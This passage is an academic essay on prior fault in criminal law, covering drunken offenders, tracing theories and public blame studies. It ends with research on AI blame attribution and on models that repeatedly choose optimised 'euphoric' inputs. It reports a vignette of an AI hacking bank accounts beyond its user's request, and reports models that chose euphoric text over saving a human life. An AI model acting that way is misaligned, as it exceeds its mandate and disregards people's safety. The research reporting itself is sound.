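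Robinson applies the same test to two drinkers. One man knows that he always beats his wife after a night out, and that he beats her worse the more he drinks. He decides to kill her, drinks heavily in order to do it, and beats her to death without being aware of the danger. Under the Model Penal Code he is guilty only of manslaughter, because he had no purpose to kill at T2. Robinson would convict him of murder. The other man kills his wife when drunk, but had no idea while drinking that he might hurt her. The Code makes him guilty of manslaughter too, but Robinson would convict him of negligent homicide at most, and possibly of nothing.

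Robinson's proposal also covers people who are neither drunk nor planning an offence. In *Fain v Commonwealth* (1879), a man who knew that he became violent when woken went to sleep in the public room of a Kentucky hotel with a gun on him, and killed someone. The court thought he deserved some punishment for his "reckless disregard of the safety of others" but knew of no law that allowed it. Robinson would convict him of reckless homicide. He would take a similar view of a short-sighted police officer who left his glasses off and shot a man he wrongly believed was holding a gun. The officer's mistake excuses the shot, but he may have known when he left his glasses off that he was risking such a mistake.

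Sometimes T1 has an earlier explanation. If an alcoholic pleads that he could not help drinking, a court might ask whether he was to blame for becoming an alcoholic. Robinson thinks this will rarely help the prosecution. The man would have had to realise, when he first drank, that drinking could lead to addiction, that addiction would later make him drink against his will, and that he would then commit this kind of offence.

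### Objections to Robinson

Alexander, in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, agrees that T1 and T2 need separate treatment but denies that they raise any theoretical problem. If a court assesses a person's culpability each time he acts, his innocence at T2 has no bearing on whether he was culpable at T1. Alexander also thinks the Model Penal Code, as he interprets it, is nearly right on this point. That view is hard to reconcile with Robinson's list of the Code's inconsistencies.

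According to Christopher's *Exculpation as Inculpation* (2017), most theorists side with Robinson on self-created defences, while the criminal law mostly bars the defence. Suppose a man taunts someone into attacking him so that he can kill the attacker in self-defence. On the theorists' view, he is justified in the killing and also criminally liable for contriving the justification, a combination Christopher finds seemingly paradoxical.

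Robinson can answer that these verdicts concern different acts. When the arsonist started the forest fire, nothing yet justified burning the farm, and he caused a harm that would otherwise have been unnecessary. This answer is convincing for the arsonist, whose first act was already a crime.

The argument that earlier fault can replace later fault is less convincing if the first act was lawful. Robinson imagines a man who sends a letter to someone with a violent temper, falsely claiming to have his stolen watch, in the hope that he will attack and can then be killed in self-defence. In a harder example, a member of the Palestine Liberation Organization walks into a public meeting of the Jewish Defense League, hoping that the people there will assault him and give him a chance to injure them. Robinson would hold both men liable. He points out that carrying tools is legal, but can be an attempted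 crime if the carrier intends to use them for a burglary. Even so, anyone may attend a public meeting, and before the attack only the visitor's intention would distinguish him from the rest of the audience. Robinson accepts that this intention would be difficult to prove.

Proof is a wider problem for the scheme, because jurors would have to decide what a defendant thought about a future event hours or days before the offence. Robinson cites a study in which individual jurors understood only 53 per cent of their instructions, but he attributes such results mainly to legal jargon and poor presentation. He thinks jurors would find his principle easier to follow than the Code's rules on intoxication because it matches their sense of justice.

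### Whether careless drinking is as bad as recklessness

Robinson's second drinker illustrates what is often called the equivalence objection. Courts that treat him as reckless assume that drinking too much is at least as bad as knowingly endangering someone's life.

Husak does not object to replacing one kind of fault with another if the replacement is at least as bad. The law already lets a prosecutor satisfy a requirement of knowledge by proving purpose, even though a person can aim at a result without being sure that it will happen. Dimock had suggested that a substitution is permissible only if proof of the replacement leads inexorably to belief in the missing element. Husak replies that, if this means logical entailment, the test would rule out substitutions that hardly anyone disputes.

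Husak doubts, however, that getting drunk is usually as bad as recklessness. He imagines that Jones kills someone by doing something he knows is dangerous. Smith does the same thing, but is too drunk to notice a danger he would have noticed sober. Husak cannot see why anyone would consider them equally culpable, unless Smith knew while he was drinking that he tends to become homicidal. He admits that such comparisons are notoriously hard to support or attack.

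Husak's other argument is that recklessness is always recklessness about something, and few people who start fires when drunk realised while drinking that they might commit arson. This argument does not depend on comparing how bad people are. He sees no reason to relax the usual rule that a defendant's mental state must match the one the offence requires. He raises a possible exception but leaves it open. If a drinker knew he might commit rape and then committed a robbery, his earlier fault concerned a more serious crime, so perhaps the mismatch matters less.

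Dimock adds that substitution can make the law harsher on drunk people than on sober ones. A sober man who hits someone by accident can argue in his defence that he did not mean to, but a drunk man who has the same accident cannot if the court treats his drunkenness as proof of the guilty mind. The law can stop people from benefiting from their own drunkenness without treating them more harshly than sober people.

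Defenders of the substitution can reply, with the Lords in *Majewski*, that getting very drunk is itself reckless. That is plausible only if drinkers generally know what they may do to other people. Husak mentions a Welsh study in which most people who committed crimes while grossly intoxicated had no previous convictions, and concludes that they could hardly have expected to commit one. The evidence is weaker than he suggests, since someone may have been violent when drunk many times without ending up in court. Even so, the reply is inadequate, because a drinker who knows that alcohol makes people aggressive is aware of a general danger, and the offence requires recklessness about a particular kind of harm.

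### Judging the offender at T2 alone

Robinson responds to the mismatch by examining more carefully the drinker's state of mind at the time of drinking. Husak thinks most drunken offenders are blameworthy at the time of the offence, and that looking for earlier fault is unnecessary.

Husak first questions the legal definition of recklessness, because it is often unclear whether someone is aware of a risk, especially if he has forgotten it or is distracted. He follows the legal theorist Peter Westen, who holds that a person's beliefs matter mainly as evidence of whether he cares enough about other people. A man who leaves out a glass of juice without knowing that somebody has poisoned it shows no lack of concern. A groom who forgets his own wedding does show a lack of concern, whatever he believed that morning, and so does a driver who hits a pedestrian while texting, even if he was too absorbed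 in his phone to think about the danger.

This view easily explains most drunken violence. A man who punches someone in a bar because he has stopped caring whether people get hurt shows too little concern when he throws the punch. He might have cared more if he had been sober, but as Tiffany puts Husak's point, that identifies a cause of his indifference, not an excuse for it. Husak's one caveat is for people who became intoxicated non-voluntarily, so a court still has to look at T1 to find out whether somebody spiked the drink.

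The view is less helpful when the defendant has lost control of his body, because it is hard to see how movements he cannot control could show what he cares about. Dimock argues that even if Husak can do without tracing, the law still needs some voluntariness requirement, and some people are too drunk to meet it.

In *Intoxication and the Act/Control/Agency Requirement* (2012), Dimock also criticises Husak's suggestion that criminal liability requires control over one's conduct. She argues that Canadian, American and German law regularly holds extremely intoxicated people liable even though they lacked control. This is a good objection if Husak is describing the law, but it does not refute a claim about what the law should be, and Dimock herself thinks the existing intoxication rules cannot be justified.

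Husak's argument therefore excludes the ordinary angry drunk from the problem but not cases of automatism such as Daviault's and Brown's. Tiffany accepts this division and limits his argument to people who lacked the control that blame requires.

### The transfer and causal accounts

Many people find it intolerable that someone should escape accountability through an excuse he culpably created. Tiffany quotes a court in Maine that worried in 1956 about murderers who would carry a revolver in one hand and a quart of liquor in the other. He distinguishes two principles that would stop them:

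- *Transfer account (tracing)*: If a person culpably does something at T1 that leads him to commit a wrong at T2, his culpability may carry over to the later act. He then counts as culpable for that act even if he did not meet the usual conditions for blame when he did it.
- *Causal account*: If a person culpably does something at T1 that leads him to do harm at T2, he may be culpable for that harm as a consequence of what he did at T1.

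The phrase "counts as" could mean that the person really is culpable at T2, or only that others are entitled to treat him as if he were. On either reading, the man in the bar is to blame for hitting a stranger with a glass. On the causal account, he is to blame for getting dangerously drunk, and the stranger's injury is a consequence of that, much as an injury might result from leaving a brick on a window ledge.

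Both the transfer principle and the causal account require foreseeability. Under Tiffany's formulation of the transfer principle for moral responsibility, the person must have had the necessary control at T1, and it must have been reasonably foreseeable to him then that he would later do harm or unjustifiably risk doing it. The causal account requires foreseeable harm.

Robinson's proposal is a causal account because it bases liability on the earlier conduct, but a court would still convict the defendant of an ordinary offence such as murder or assault. Tiffany would create a new offence, called dangerous intoxication or dangerous intoxication causing harm. The difference matters for crimes that require more than negligence, such as sexual assault in Canada, which requires intention. Tiffany's offence would cover a man who was merely careless about the danger at T1. Under Robinson's rule,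 he would not be guilty of sexual assault and might not be guilty of anything.

Section 323a of the German Criminal Code already punishes dangerous intoxication, but does not require that the harm was foreseeable. Husak considers the most promising reform proposed by others to be a different offence, that of committing the *actus reus* of some other crime while intoxicated. That wording also omits foreseeability, so it would convict Brown, whom Tiffany would acquit.

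### Jeff, who made himself callous

Manuel Vargas's *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) challenged the transfer account with cases in which somebody seems blameworthy although he could not have foreseen what he would do. In the best known case, which Tiffany discusses, Jeff is a middle-aged man whose job includes telling employees they have been laid off, which he does rudely and with no thought for their feelings. At 15 he had decided to become more of a jerk because he thought girls at school would like him better. The plan worked so well that he can no longer see why other people's feelings should matter.

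Jeff seems blameworthy for how he treats the employees. Vargas stipulates that Jeff cannot now appreciate the reasons against it, so a defender of tracing has to find an earlier fault. The obvious candidate is the teenage plan, but a 15-year-old boy who wants to impress his classmates has no idea that he will one day dismiss people. So either the transfer account cannot explain why Jeff is blameworthy, or foreseeability is not required.

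John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that whether Jeff could have foreseen the outcome depends on how one describes it. He could not have foreseen that he would dismiss those employees on that day in that manner, and it is doubtful that he could have foreseen dismissing anyone at all. But he could reasonably have been expected to know that if he became a jerk, he would eventually treat some people badly. Fischer and Tognazzini think this is enough to make him responsible for how he dismissed these particular employees.

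The description of what a person must foresee has to be somewhat general. A man who drives home drunk cannot foresee which cyclist he will hit, and nobody thinks this clears him. But a very general description makes almost everything foreseeable. Anyone who drinks heavily can expect to do something regrettable, and that cannot be enough to make him responsible for a killing.

Jeff's case also resembles that of Robinson's alcoholic, since in both a choice in youth begins a long chain of events. Robinson requires the young drinker to have had the relevant fault towards the eventual offence, and concludes that he almost never did. Fischer and Tognazzini would find it much easier to trace responsibility back through such a chain.

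They also question whether Jeff is incapable of responding to reasons, which may be a stronger objection to Vargas's example. People often act out of habit, without reflection, and can still be responsible for what they do. Tiffany is inclined to agree, though he grants Vargas's assumption for the sake of argument. If they are right, Jeff is to blame for what he does now, and his adolescence is irrelevant.

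### Tiffany's objection about scope

Tiffany thinks Fischer and Tognazzini wrongly assume that someone who is culpable for an outcome under one description is culpable for it under every other description. His counterexample is the Canadian case of Cindy Talock, who drank three cups of vodka punch over several hours at a party without knowing that somebody had added a date-rape drug. She then tried to drive home in a state akin to automatism. She might be to blame for "doing something ill-advised", a description that fits telling an off-colour joke as well as trying to drive, but it does not follow that she is to blame for driving.

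He would replace the false principle with a limit on what a person is culpable for. A person is culpable for an outcome only if it was reasonably foreseeable under the same description for which others blame him. Jeff could foresee that he would treat people badly, so they may blame him for that. They may blame him for wronging particular employees only if he could have foreseen that too.

Tiffany illustrates the difference with two apologies. Jeff might apologise to an employee for having been so cruel to her, or he might offer a general apology for being a jerk to anyone who has suffered from it. Most people think he owes the employee a personal apology. According to Tiffany, Jeff's teenage plan can support only the general apology.

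The restriction is persuasive about Talock, but it seems too strict about victims. A drunk driver who hits a cyclist surely owes her a personal apology, even though he never knew she existed. Tiffany could answer that the driver's ill will was not directed at the cyclist, whereas Jeff's contempt was directed at the person sitting in front of him. This answer narrows the objection to the claim that foreseeing harm at T1 differs from having contempt for someone at T2. The objection does not show that a person is answerable only to victims he could have identified beforehand.

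A defender of tracing could hold Jeff responsible only for the distress he causes, not for his contempt. Tiffany replies that this would make the transfer account indistinguishable from the causal one. The transfer account was attractive mainly because it seemed to explain why people resent Jeff's attitude as well as its effects.

### Tiffany's objection about degree

Tiffany also argues that the transfer account blames people to the wrong degree. He starts from the legal principle of contemporaneity. Picking up someone's book is not a crime, but picking it up intending to keep it is. Killing a person on purpose is a different and worse wrong than killing him recklessly. He thinks the mental state is part of what makes an action a particular wrong, because it shows how much concern the person had for others. A court that combines an intention from T1 with a bodily movement from T2 therefore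 convicts the defendant of an action he never performed.

He tests this on two imaginary versions of Barry Kingston, the man whose drink a blackmailer had spiked. Both take the drug knowingly. Purposeful-Kingston takes it to lower his inhibitions so that he can abuse an unconscious boy. Negligent-Kingston knows that the drug lowers inhibitions and, given his inclinations, he ought not to take it, but he is unaware of any particular danger and does not know that a boy is in the next room.

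The accounts agree about Purposeful-Kingston. He has the same intention when he takes the drug as when he abuses the boy, so his will is equally bad at both times. Whichever time a court examines, he is as blameworthy as someone who committed the same assault sober. Cases of people who get drunk in order to commit a crime are therefore a poor test of theories of *actio libera in causa*, although they dominate discussions of it.

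The two accounts differ on Negligent-Kingston. If his decision to take the drug can substitute for an intention to commit sexual assault, he is as guilty as Purposeful-Kingston. On the causal account, he is culpable for negligently causing what happened to the boy. Tiffany considers this a decisive advantage over Canada's revised section 33.1, which allows a court to convict a negligent drinker of a crime that requires intention.

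The transfer account could avoid this result by carrying over only the fault the person actually had. A negligent drinker would then count as having committed the later act negligently. German courts do something similar when they apply the negligent form of *actio libera in causa*. Tiffany considers the same approach in Jeff's case. If people blame Jeff only as much as his foolish teenage plan deserves, their blame fits the plan, but they cannot explain why they resent the man he became more strongly. If they blame him for the full cruelty of the dismissals, they attribute to him a worse will than he had at 15.

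Tiffany's argument is stronger against using prior fault to replace a missing intention than against using it to withhold an excuse. A court that constructs an offence against someone who was unconscious of what he was doing has to supply a mental state that did not exist, whereas a defendant whose excuse is blocked may have had the mental state. Negligent-Kingston, for example, intends to abuse the boy at T2, and tracing is needed only to stop him from pleading that he could not resist. Tiffany recognises the distinction, and calls the mental element of an offence *narrow culpability* and the general capacities that make someone blameworthy *broad culpability*. He holds that the degree of blame should reflect the quality of the person's will when he was responsible. But a defender of tracing can reply that the will at T2 was Negligent-Kingston's own and that he was at fault for being unable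 to restrain it.

### What the causal account owes to moral luck

Suppose two people drink the same amount in the same frame of mind. One falls asleep, and the other enters a state of automatism and attacks somebody. Neither has any control over which he does. Whether the attacker is more blameworthy depends on whether there is *resultant moral luck*, that is, whether how an action turns out can affect how much blame a person deserves for it, even when the outcome was beyond his control.

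The standard example of resultant moral luck is a pair of equally reckless drivers, only one of whom kills a pedestrian. People who reject this kind of luck think the drivers equally blameworthy because neither controlled whether someone would be in the road. Tiffany argues that they should also think the drinkers equally blameworthy, because a person in automatism has no more control over what his body does than a gunman has over a bullet he has already fired.

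The causal account easily accommodates this because it treats the attack as a consequence of the drinking. Those who accept resultant moral luck can say that the attack makes the drinker more blameworthy, while those who reject it can say that only the drinking affects blame. Defenders of the transfer account have to explain why uncontrolled conduct should increase a person's blame if uncontrolled consequences do not.

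Most people think that Daviault deserves more blame than a man who drank as much and slept until morning. Supporters of the causal account can agree only by accepting resultant moral luck, which many philosophers reject. The transfer account appears to support this judgment without assuming such luck, although Tiffany takes that as a sign that the account leaves something unexplained.

The comparison with a bullet also fits a man whose brain has lost touch with what his body is doing better than it fits Jeff. It fits Jeff badly because he chooses his words and understands that he is dismissing someone. Tiffany concedes that if Jeff cannot appreciate the reasons against cruelty, the causal account treats his behaviour like a machine's malfunction. Anyone who still resents Jeff's attitude needs a different explanation of why that resentment is justified.

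The causal account would produce some acquittals that the public would dislike. Tiffany would not hold Brown culpable for the assault, because the trial judge found that Brown's reaction to the mushrooms was not reasonably foreseeable. Tiffany's verdict on Daviault depends on facts that the Supreme Court's judgment did not record. A man with a history of abusive behaviour could expect that heavy drinking might make him violent, and Tiffany thinks the same could be true of someone drinking at a sexually charged fraternity party. If Daviault's case had no such circumstances, a court might have to find that the assault was not foreseeable and that he was not liable. Tiffany is not entirely comfortable with this, but points out that a transfer account with a foreseeability requirement would give the same result.

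### Explaining the cases without tracing

Philosophers who believe that responsibility requires control have often used tracing to handle drunkenness. The drunk man lacks control at T2, when he does harm, so they trace his responsibility to an earlier time when he had it. Matt King's *Traction without Tracing* (2014) and Craig Agule's *Resisting Tracing's Siren Song* (2016) argue that tracing is unnecessary. Tiffany reads both as defending a causal account like his own. That account requires no exception to the control requirement, because the man controlled his drinking and the harm is one of its consequences.

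In *Responsibility, Tracing, and Consequences* (2012), Andrew Khoury rejects resultant moral luck as well as tracing, so on his view nothing the drinker does after losing control can make him more blameworthy. Two people who took the same risk at T1 in the same frame of mind deserve the same blame, even if only one of them hurt someone.

The disagreement with Khoury is about luck in general and has little to do with drunkenness in particular. Tiffany defends resultant moral luck in a separate paper, *Inclusive Blameworthiness and the Wrongfulness of Causing Harm* (2023), but he designed his argument against tracing so that people who reject such luck could also accept it.

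Defenders of tracing can cite Jeff's contempt in reply to King and Agule, since blaming him only for a teenage decision and its consequences seems to leave out the worst thing about him. But there are other ways to explain why he is blameworthy for his contempt. If Jeff can still respond to reasons, as Fischer and Tognazzini themselves suggest, he is responsible in the ordinary way. Other philosophers hold that an attitude as ugly as Jeff's is enough for blame, whether or not he could have had a better one. This position is close to Husak's view of the drunken offender, and it makes Jeff blameworthy today regardless of his past.

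Together, these explanations account for most of the cases that tracing was meant to explain. Someone who still has control at T2 and shows contempt or indifference is to blame for what he does then, while someone who has lost control may be to blame for how he lost it and for the harm that foreseeably followed. Tracing remains appealing mainly in intermediate cases, where a person acts intentionally but has culpably made himself unable to act better.

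### Conditions that most positions share

Husak does not need any fault at T1 for most offenders, and English courts convict drinkers of basic intent offences without asking what they could have foreseen. But those who do base responsibility on prior fault mostly agree that four conditions must hold:

1. *A responsible agent at T1.* The person had the capacities that blame requires when he brought on the condition or failed to guard against it. If he lacked them, his responsibility would have to rest on some still earlier choice.
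2. *A real choice.* He could have avoided the condition, and had no good excuse or justification for bringing it on. Someone who was forced to drink, or whose drink was spiked, does not meet this requirement.
3. *Foreseeability.* At T1 he foresaw the later harm, or a reasonable person in his position would have foreseen it. Some theorists, including Alexander and his co-author Kimberly Ferzan, accept only actual awareness of the risk. There is also disagreement about how specific the foreseeable harm must be, although a risk that "something bad" will happen is too vague for Robinson and Tiffany.
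4. *A causal link to T2.* What he did at T1 led to the harm, and the harm was of the kind that made his earlier conduct blameworthy.

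## Studies of what drinkers foresee and how people judge prior fault

A rule that blames drinkers for foreseeable harm rests on the assumption that they can tell at T1 what they may do at T2. Judges who defend prior-fault rules as common sense also assume that the public agrees. Researchers can test both assumptions, but the evidence on the second is more direct.

### The fault in getting drunk

The British Academy's *Understanding the ‘Fault’ in Prior-Fault Intoxication* describes an ongoing project that combines legal and neuroscientific methods to define what intoxicated offenders did wrong. Goldberg and colleagues had already brought together lawyers and a psychologist, Hans Crombag.

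Crombag, the lawyer John Child and their colleagues have worked on the same problem, asking what is wrong with becoming intoxicated and whether it can substitute for a missing intention hours later. Earlier scientific work on the guilty mind examined how people experience states such as intention, and whether jurors understand a judge's directions about them.

The fault might lie in deciding to start drinking or in failing to stop after the fourth glass. By then the drinker may already judge risk less well than he did when sober, so T1, the time of the prior fault, may be harder to pinpoint than the doctrines suggest. It is even harder to pinpoint for an addict. *Bridging the Gap* (Goldberg and Sinclair-House, 2025) considers how compatible legal and behavioural perspectives on intoxication and addiction are.

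Evidence about what drinkers expect would help settle whether they are reckless, but it would be less decisive about negligence. If a survey found that most drinkers never think about the risk of violence, a court could conclude either that their ignorance is reasonable or that most drinkers are careless.

### What alcohol changes

Whether a drinker could have foreseen that he would stop caring about other people depends partly on whether alcohol has that effect. Some researchers have studied this with the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large person into its path, which most people refuse to do.

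In two studies in French bars, Duke and Bègue found that drinkers with more alcohol in their blood were more willing to approve of pushing. Duke and Bègue attributed this to reduced empathy, but they did not measure empathy. The drinkers also chose how much to drink, so the heavier drinkers may have differed from the others before they started drinking.

Francis, Gummerum and colleagues (2019), in *Alcohol, empathy, and morality*, gave 48 psychology students a placebo, a low dose of alcohol or a higher dose, with 16 students in each group. Before and after drinking, the students rated their feelings towards happy, sad and neutral faces, and the pain shown in pictures. They also judged written dilemmas and acted out the footbridge dilemma in virtual reality.

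After the higher dose, students responded inappropriately to the faces, much as people with strong psychopathic traits do. Alcohol did not affect their empathy for pain, their moral judgments or what they did on the virtual bridge. With only 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

In *Effects of Acute Alcohol Intoxication on Empathic Neural Responses for Pain*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2018) scanned the brains of healthy social drinkers as they looked at pictures of body parts in painful situations. Each person did this once after alcohol and once after a placebo, without knowing which was which. Alcohol reduced the response to other people's pain in only one region, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. It also impaired communication between the right anterior insula and areas involved in attention.

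*Alcohol and morality* (Paruzel-Czachura, Pypno and Sorokowski, 2023) reports a stronger effect. A single drink was enough to make people declare that they would harm others, though declaring this to a researcher is very different from actually harming someone.

Husak disputes the conventional wisdom about what intoxicants do, and these results are too uneven to show that alcohol simply removes people's concern for others. They provide little evidence about men like Daviault, who had drunk far more than anyone would be given in a laboratory. The researchers also set out to measure how alcohol changes people, not whether people foresee those changes.

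### How people punish drunk offenders

In *Justice, Liability, and Blame*, Robinson and Darley (1995) compared Robinson's ideas about prior fault with the intuitions of members of the public, using eleven versions of a story about a man whose girlfriend has become attracted to his roommate. The man is sober in two versions. He plans to kill the roommate in one and only to beat him severely in the other, but the roommate dies in both.

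In the other nine versions, the man is too drunk to be aware of the consequences when he kills. Robinson and Darley varied what he had planned before drinking and how he got so drunk. In the careless version, for example, he never read the warning on his back medication that it could react with alcohol.

Respondents chose a sentence on a scale where 8 meant 15 years in prison, 9 meant 30 years, 10 meant life and 11 meant death. The table gives their average scores for the drunk killer.

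| Plan before drinking | Got drunk on purpose | Knew he might get very drunk | Got very drunk through carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| To kill his roommate | 9.89 | 9.78 | 9.46 |
| To beat his roommate severely | 8.82 | 8.56 | 8.37 |
| No violence | 8.38 | 8.02 | 7.89 |

The sober man scored 9.54 if he had planned to kill and 9.02 if he had planned only a beating. Under the Model Penal Code's rule on intoxication, all nine drunk killings would be manslaughter, but the respondents distinguished between them. Averaged across the table, a plan to kill added about 1.6 points compared with no plan of violence (p = .01). Getting drunk on purpose added about 0.5 points compared with getting drunk through carelessness (p = .051).

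This supports Robinson's view that fault towards the later harm matters more than fault towards the drunkenness. But the gap between the two effects may be exaggerated, because respondents thought the careless drinker was partly aware of the danger of mixing alcohol with his medication.

The scores in the top row are weak evidence that people trace blame back to T1. Although the story described the planned killer as barely able to stand, respondents thought he was practically certain at T2 that he would cause a death. They may have punished him for an intention they believed he still had.

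The bottom row is more informative. The respondents were much harsher there than Robinson, who would convict such a man of negligent homicide at most. The lowest score in the table corresponds to about 14 years in prison. Robinson and Darley suggest that respondents disliked the man for drinking while angry, and wanted to lock up anyone who beats someone on the head with a lead pipe. The victim was also different in these versions, a friend who was helping the man home.

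The experiment did not include a sober man who killed without a plan, so it cannot show whether drunkenness made respondents more or less severe. Work by Chelsea Galoni, Kelly Goldsmith and Hal Hershfield, described in a UCLA Anderson Review research brief, found leniency towards drunk offenders, but only for violent crimes. The researchers think people partly blame the alcohol and see the violence as unrepresentative of who the offender really is. That explanation would not fit a man who planned the killing while sober.

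Gómez-Bellvís, Castro Toledo and colleagues (2024) tested *actio libera in causa* directly in *The attribution of empirical desert in complex contexts*, comparing how participants judged offenders who had impaired themselves intentionally and offenders who had done so negligently. Participants disregarded motives and moral character when the intoxication was intentional, but considered them when it was negligent. They may have turned to character when they could not judge from the earlier fault alone. The popular intuition that character matters in these cases conflicts with the German rule against punishing character.

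People are more forgiving when someone is not to blame for being intoxicated. Robinson (2013), in *Principles of Adjudication*, reports that they treat involuntary intoxication much like insanity. They accept both confusion and loss of control as excuses, and the more impaired someone was, the more likely they are to excuse him. The public might therefore have been more lenient toward Barry Kingston than the House of Lords was, depending on how much they thought the drug had weakened his self-control.

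Robinson and Darley think lawmakers should care about such findings because people may be less willing to obey a criminal code that conflicts with their sense of justice. This is a good reason to find out what the public thinks, but the public can still be wrong, as the Supreme Court's decision to strike down Canada's first section 33.1 illustrates.

### Who people blame when an AI system causes harm

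Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States about an AI system that hacks into hundreds of bank accounts. In one experiment, 159 participants rated how much they blamed the user, the AI and the developer on separate scales from 0 to 100.

Some participants read that a malicious user had told the AI to break into the bank. In this version, the developer had discovered in testing that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. Others read that the user had asked only for money, that the AI had chosen to hack the bank, and that the developer had not tested it adequately.

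| Party | Average blame: developer knew of the danger, user asked for the hack | Average blame: developer failed to test properly, user asked only for money |
|---|---|---|
| User | 87.5 | 36.4 |
| AI system | 49.2 | 68.5 |
| Developer | 77.8 | 82.2 |

Participants blamed the two developers about equally, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Yet they rated the developer that had seen the test results as better able to foresee the harm, at 80.8 compared with 61.7 for the other. Criminal lawyers normally consider it worse to ignore a known danger than to overlook one.

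The comparison does not isolate the effect of the developer's knowledge, because the user's request changed too. A malicious user may have drawn some blame away from the developer that knew. Moreover, this developer had discovered a dangerous capability, which is not quite the same as a susceptibility to corrupting inputs.

Other results suggest caution about treating these ratings as a measure of what anyone deserves. In an earlier experiment that did not mention a developer, participants gave the user who asked only for money an average blame score of 49.7. His score fell to 36.4 in the version with a negligent developer, even though he had also left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado left out the developer but described the AI as a language model that directs a separate tool, and the user's score was 28.2 for the same request.

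Participants also blamed the AI less than they blamed a person for the same decision. The AI's average blame was 73.8 when it received a vague instruction to make money and chose to hack the bank, compared with 93.9 for a man who did the same thing after an AI gave him the instruction.

Carro and Lagnado's participants could give everyone a high score, but a court dividing compensation has to make the shares add up to 100 per cent. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault this way as mock jurors. Each judged two of four accidents involving generative AI. They first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the deployer (the company that provided the AI system). They then learned that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and divided the fault again without it.

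In the first round, 36 per cent of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Doing so was only weakly correlated with thinking that the AI systems they use have minds. The correlation was 0.12 for abilities such as planning and self-control, and 0.11 for experiences such as pain and pleasure.

Three participants initially gave 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI, but they reassigned the AI's share differently. One moved all of it to the deployer. Another increased the other three shares in proportion, to 12 per cent for the victim, 47 for the deployer and 41 for the user. The third gave 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the deployer and 45 to the user, so the deployer's share fell even though the AI no longer had one.

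Participants had assigned the AI some fault in 97 judgments, and in 73 per cent of these they moved at least part of its share to the victim or the user. That figure includes cases where they only scaled up the remaining shares in proportion. If only larger increases are counted, the figure is 27 per cent. One participant took the opposite view: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

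Nguyen and colleagues also asked who had contributed to each accident, and whether those parties were obliged and able to prevent it. The answers predicted fault fairly well. When one party ranked above another on these questions, it received at least as much fault in 84 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent when the researchers shuffled the shares of fault at random. People therefore seem to judge AI accidents largely by what each party should have done beforehand, which is close to the reasoning behind prior fault.

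They applied this to victims as well. One victim had a history of kidney problems, followed a diet plan written by an AI and ignored its advice to see a doctor. With the AI excluded from the calculation, participants assigned him 64 per cent of the fault on average. Nguyen and colleagues did not vary what the deployer knew in advance, and neither they nor Carro and Lagnado asked about an AI that had sought out the input that corrupted it.

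## Experiments on AI models that choose or meet inputs that change their conduct

Three of the four conditions for prior fault involve factual questions that researchers can test on a model: whether it chose the input, whether it could predict the effect, and whether the input changed what it did later. These experiments do not address the fourth condition, that the model was a responsible agent at T1. "Choose" here means only that a model picked one option when others were available.

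*AI Wellbeing* (2026), a Center for AI Safety paper by Richard Ren, Kunyang Li and colleagues, reports the experiment that most resembles offering a model a drink. The Center is a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI.

### How researchers made euphorics

Ren and his colleagues first measured the preferences of 56 models. They put pairs of conversations, images or audio clips into a model's context and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". The conversations ranged from debugging code to comforting a distressed user, and were formatted as if the model had taken part in them. The researchers used many such answers to calculate a score for each item, positive if the model treated it as good and negative if it treated it as bad.

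They measured what they call *functional wellbeing*, meaning behaviour that would indicate good or bad welfare in a being that clearly has moral status. They do not claim that models feel anything.

Of the categories that the Center for AI Safety lists for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, jailbreak attempts scored lowest, at −1.63. Conversations with a user in crisis scored −1.34, and creative work scored +1.32. Because the model rates jailbreaks, the best-known kind of corrupting input, so low, it is unlikely to seek them out. Developers train models to refuse jailbreaks, which may also have lowered the score.

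The researchers then made inputs designed to score as high as possible, which they call *euphorics*, and others designed to score as low as possible, which they call *dysphorics*. For text, they used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding successful outputs, to write descriptions that a model would prefer to the alternatives. One result is a cosy scene with warm sunlight, children's laughter and the smell of fresh bread. For images, they started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the model's preference. People still see noise in these images, but models describe kittens, baby pandas and a woman holding a laughing baby.

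*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the research, reports that when a model ranked the images together with 644 written descriptions, it placed the euphoric images above 97 to 100 per cent of the descriptions, including one in which cancer is cured. The euphoric images also raised the model's rating of its own happiness from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7 and made its open-ended answers more positive. The researchers had optimised only the choice between A and B, so they take these other changes as evidence that all the measures reflect something in common.

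### Choosing the euphoric option again and again

Rating an image highly does not show that a model would choose to see it. To test this, the researchers gave a model four options that looked the same and showed it an image after each choice. Each option led to a different kind of image: euphoric, pleasant natural, unpleasant natural or dysphoric. The researchers did not tell the model which was which. It had to try each option once in the first four rounds and could then choose freely.

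*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports how often three of Alibaba's Qwen models picked the euphoric option over 100 rounds. A model choosing at random would pick it 25 per cent of the time. Qwen 2.5 VL 32B picked it 61 per cent of the time, Qwen 3 VL 32B 78 per cent and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B 82 per cent.

This is good evidence for the first condition, at least for these three models, because they learned from experience what each option led to and went back to one of them. The Center for AI Safety calls this "addiction-like behavior", and the news report *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) refers to "human-like levels of addiction". But people with an addiction typically carry on even when it harms their health, finances or work. The four options differed only in the images they led to, so returning to one of them shows a preference but not a willingness to keep choosing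 it despite harm.

The Center for AI Safety also reports that, in contrived settings, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. This sounds more like addiction because the models passed up something important. However, the researchers had optimised the text to win hypothetical comparisons, which makes the result less surprising. No life depended on the answer, and a model might answer differently if it had to take an action it believed was real.

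### An inducement more than an intoxicant

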